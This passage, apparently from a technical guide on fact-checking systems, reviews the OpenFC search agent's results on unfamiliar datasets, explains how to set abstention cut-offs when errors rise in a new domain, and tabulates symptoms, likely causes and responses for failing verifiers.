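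A search agent replaces the retriever too. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide at each step whether to search the web, read a page or stop and give a verdict. The model first learned from 4,361 successful searches that GPT-5.1 had corrected step by step. Reinforcement learning on 7,483 harder examples then rewarded correct verdicts, valid tool use and efficient searching. The table gives accuracy and macro-F1 on the three datasets not used in training.

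| System | ClaimPlus (recent general claims) | Climate-FEVER | HealthFC (health claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 55.0 / 46.4 | 42.3 / 35.8 | 30.0 / 36.1 |
| OpenFC | 65.6 / 62.2 | 47.2 / 39.2 | 57.3 / 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 without search | 51.3 / 41.1 | 48.6 / 34.3 | 61.5 / 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 66.9 / 66.9 | 45.6 / 30.3 | 55.9 / 55.8 |

Training clearly improved the small model on all three. Wang and colleagues emphasise that OpenFC averages 70.4% accuracy over six datasets, against 65.0% for GPT-5.4 with search, but that lead comes almost entirely from the three datasets whose training claims OpenFC had seen. OpenFC averages 84.1% on those datasets and GPT-5.4 averages 73.8%, while on the unfamiliar datasets the averages are 56.7% and 56.1%. Those last two accuracies are also low. For comparison, always answering NEI would be right on 56.4% of HealthFC's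 claims, although its macro-F1 would be only 24.

OpenFC correctly labelled only 5.7% of Climate-FEVER's NEI claims. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may be reasonable, because a web search may find evidence that was missing from Climate-FEVER's five Wikipedia sentences. Wang and colleagues dropped SciFact's NEI claims for this reason but kept Climate-FEVER's. Search also lowered GPT-5.4's recall on HealthFC's NEI claims from 60% to 46%, so finding more material seems to encourage definite verdicts, whether or not the material justifies them.

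OpenFC takes considerable resources to run. It makes about nine tool calls per claim, or 90,000 for 10,000 claims, and a second model has to summarise each page it reads. The practice stage alone took eight A100 processors four and a half days. The verdicts also depend on a commercial search engine whose results can change from day to day, which makes errors harder to reproduce. In the tests, the tools filtered out professional fact-checks and anything published after the claim, whereas an operator would usually want the latest evidence.

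An ablation shows why developers need target labels even when training goes well. A plainer version of the practice stage raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points on all three familiar datasets but lowered it from 62.5% to 52.5% on ClaimPlus, so developers who looked only at the familiar datasets would have adopted the plainer version.

### Abstaining

When no repair is good enough, the system can abstain on claims it is likely to get wrong and pass them to a person. Two numbers describe such a policy: coverage (the share of claims the system gives a verdict on) and the error rate among those claims. Operators usually choose a confidence cut-off that keeps the error rate below a target.

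Suppose an operator wants no more than 5% errors and chooses a cut-off of 0.90 on 1,000 source claims. These are the results on the source claims and on 1,000 target claims:

| Confidence | Source claims | Source errors | Target claims | Target errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 400 | 8 (2%) | 300 | 24 (8%) |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 22 (11%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Below 0.90 | 400 | 120 (30%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |

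On the source claims, coverage is 60% and the error rate is 30 / 600 = 5%. On the target claims, coverage falls only to 50%, but the error rate rises to 64 / 500 = 12.8%. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 lowers coverage to 30% and still leaves an error rate of 8%. The abstention rate is a poor indicator of the rise in errors because the verifier has become less accurate at every level of confidence.

The operator needs to set the cut-off using some labelled claims from the target domain, then check it on others from the same domain. If a random sample of 200 accepted claims contains four errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. With five errors, that would be in doubt. Trying many cut-offs on the same 200 claims and keeping the best would make the error rate look lower than it is.

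The target error rate should depend on how bad a wrong verdict is compared with the expense of a human review. If a wrong verdict is as bad as paying for ten reviews, the system should abstain whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. Abstaining more often also gives reviewers more work. In the example, raising the cut-off on the target claims increases the number they must review from 500 to 700 per thousand.

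Operators should record coverage for each verdict, since a policy can reach its target by abstaining on nearly all refuted claims. They should also keep abstentions separate from "not enough information" (NEI) verdicts, which the failed agreement rule did not do.

### From symptom to response

Several causes can act at once, so the operator should change one part at a time and repeat the confirming test after each change. All the labels for these tests should come from the target claims, and some should come from a random audit.

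| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision changes but recall for each verdict holds | A new mix of verdicts | Compare recall and verdict shares on a random labelled sample | Re-estimate the shares and correct the scores |
| Confidence is higher than accuracy | Miscalibration | Compare the two on labelled target claims | Recalibrate, and reset conformal thresholds |
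| True claims return as NEI, but the verifier is right when given the evidence | The retriever or the collection | Measure recall at k, compare with BM25 and look for missing documents | Add documents, retrieve more or adapt the retriever |
| False evidence multiplies as the collection grows | The verifier misjudges related abstracts | Test it on related evidence that settles nothing | Train on such NEI examples and reset thresholds on the full collection |
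| Errors persist with the right evidence | Unfamiliar language or topics | Measure the transfer gap with annotated evidence | Train on a few target examples or try a stronger general model |
| Verdicts survive removal of the evidence | Memory or a shortcut | Remove all the evidence, then edit it to reverse the verdict | Train with evidence missing and add contrasting pairs |
| Confident errors share a pattern and no detector reacts | A new labelling rule | Relabel a random sample under the current rule | Revise the prompt or training labels |
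| The system repeats an overturned finding | Outdated evidence | Supply the newer study | Update the collection or add live search |
| Accepted AI-written claims are often wrong after many attempts | Selection by the verifier | Audit accepted claims by number of attempts | Limit attempts and check the claims with independent evidence |
| No repair reaches the target error rate | A verifier too weak for these claims | Measure errors at several cut-offs, then check one on new labels | Abstain and pass the claims to people |
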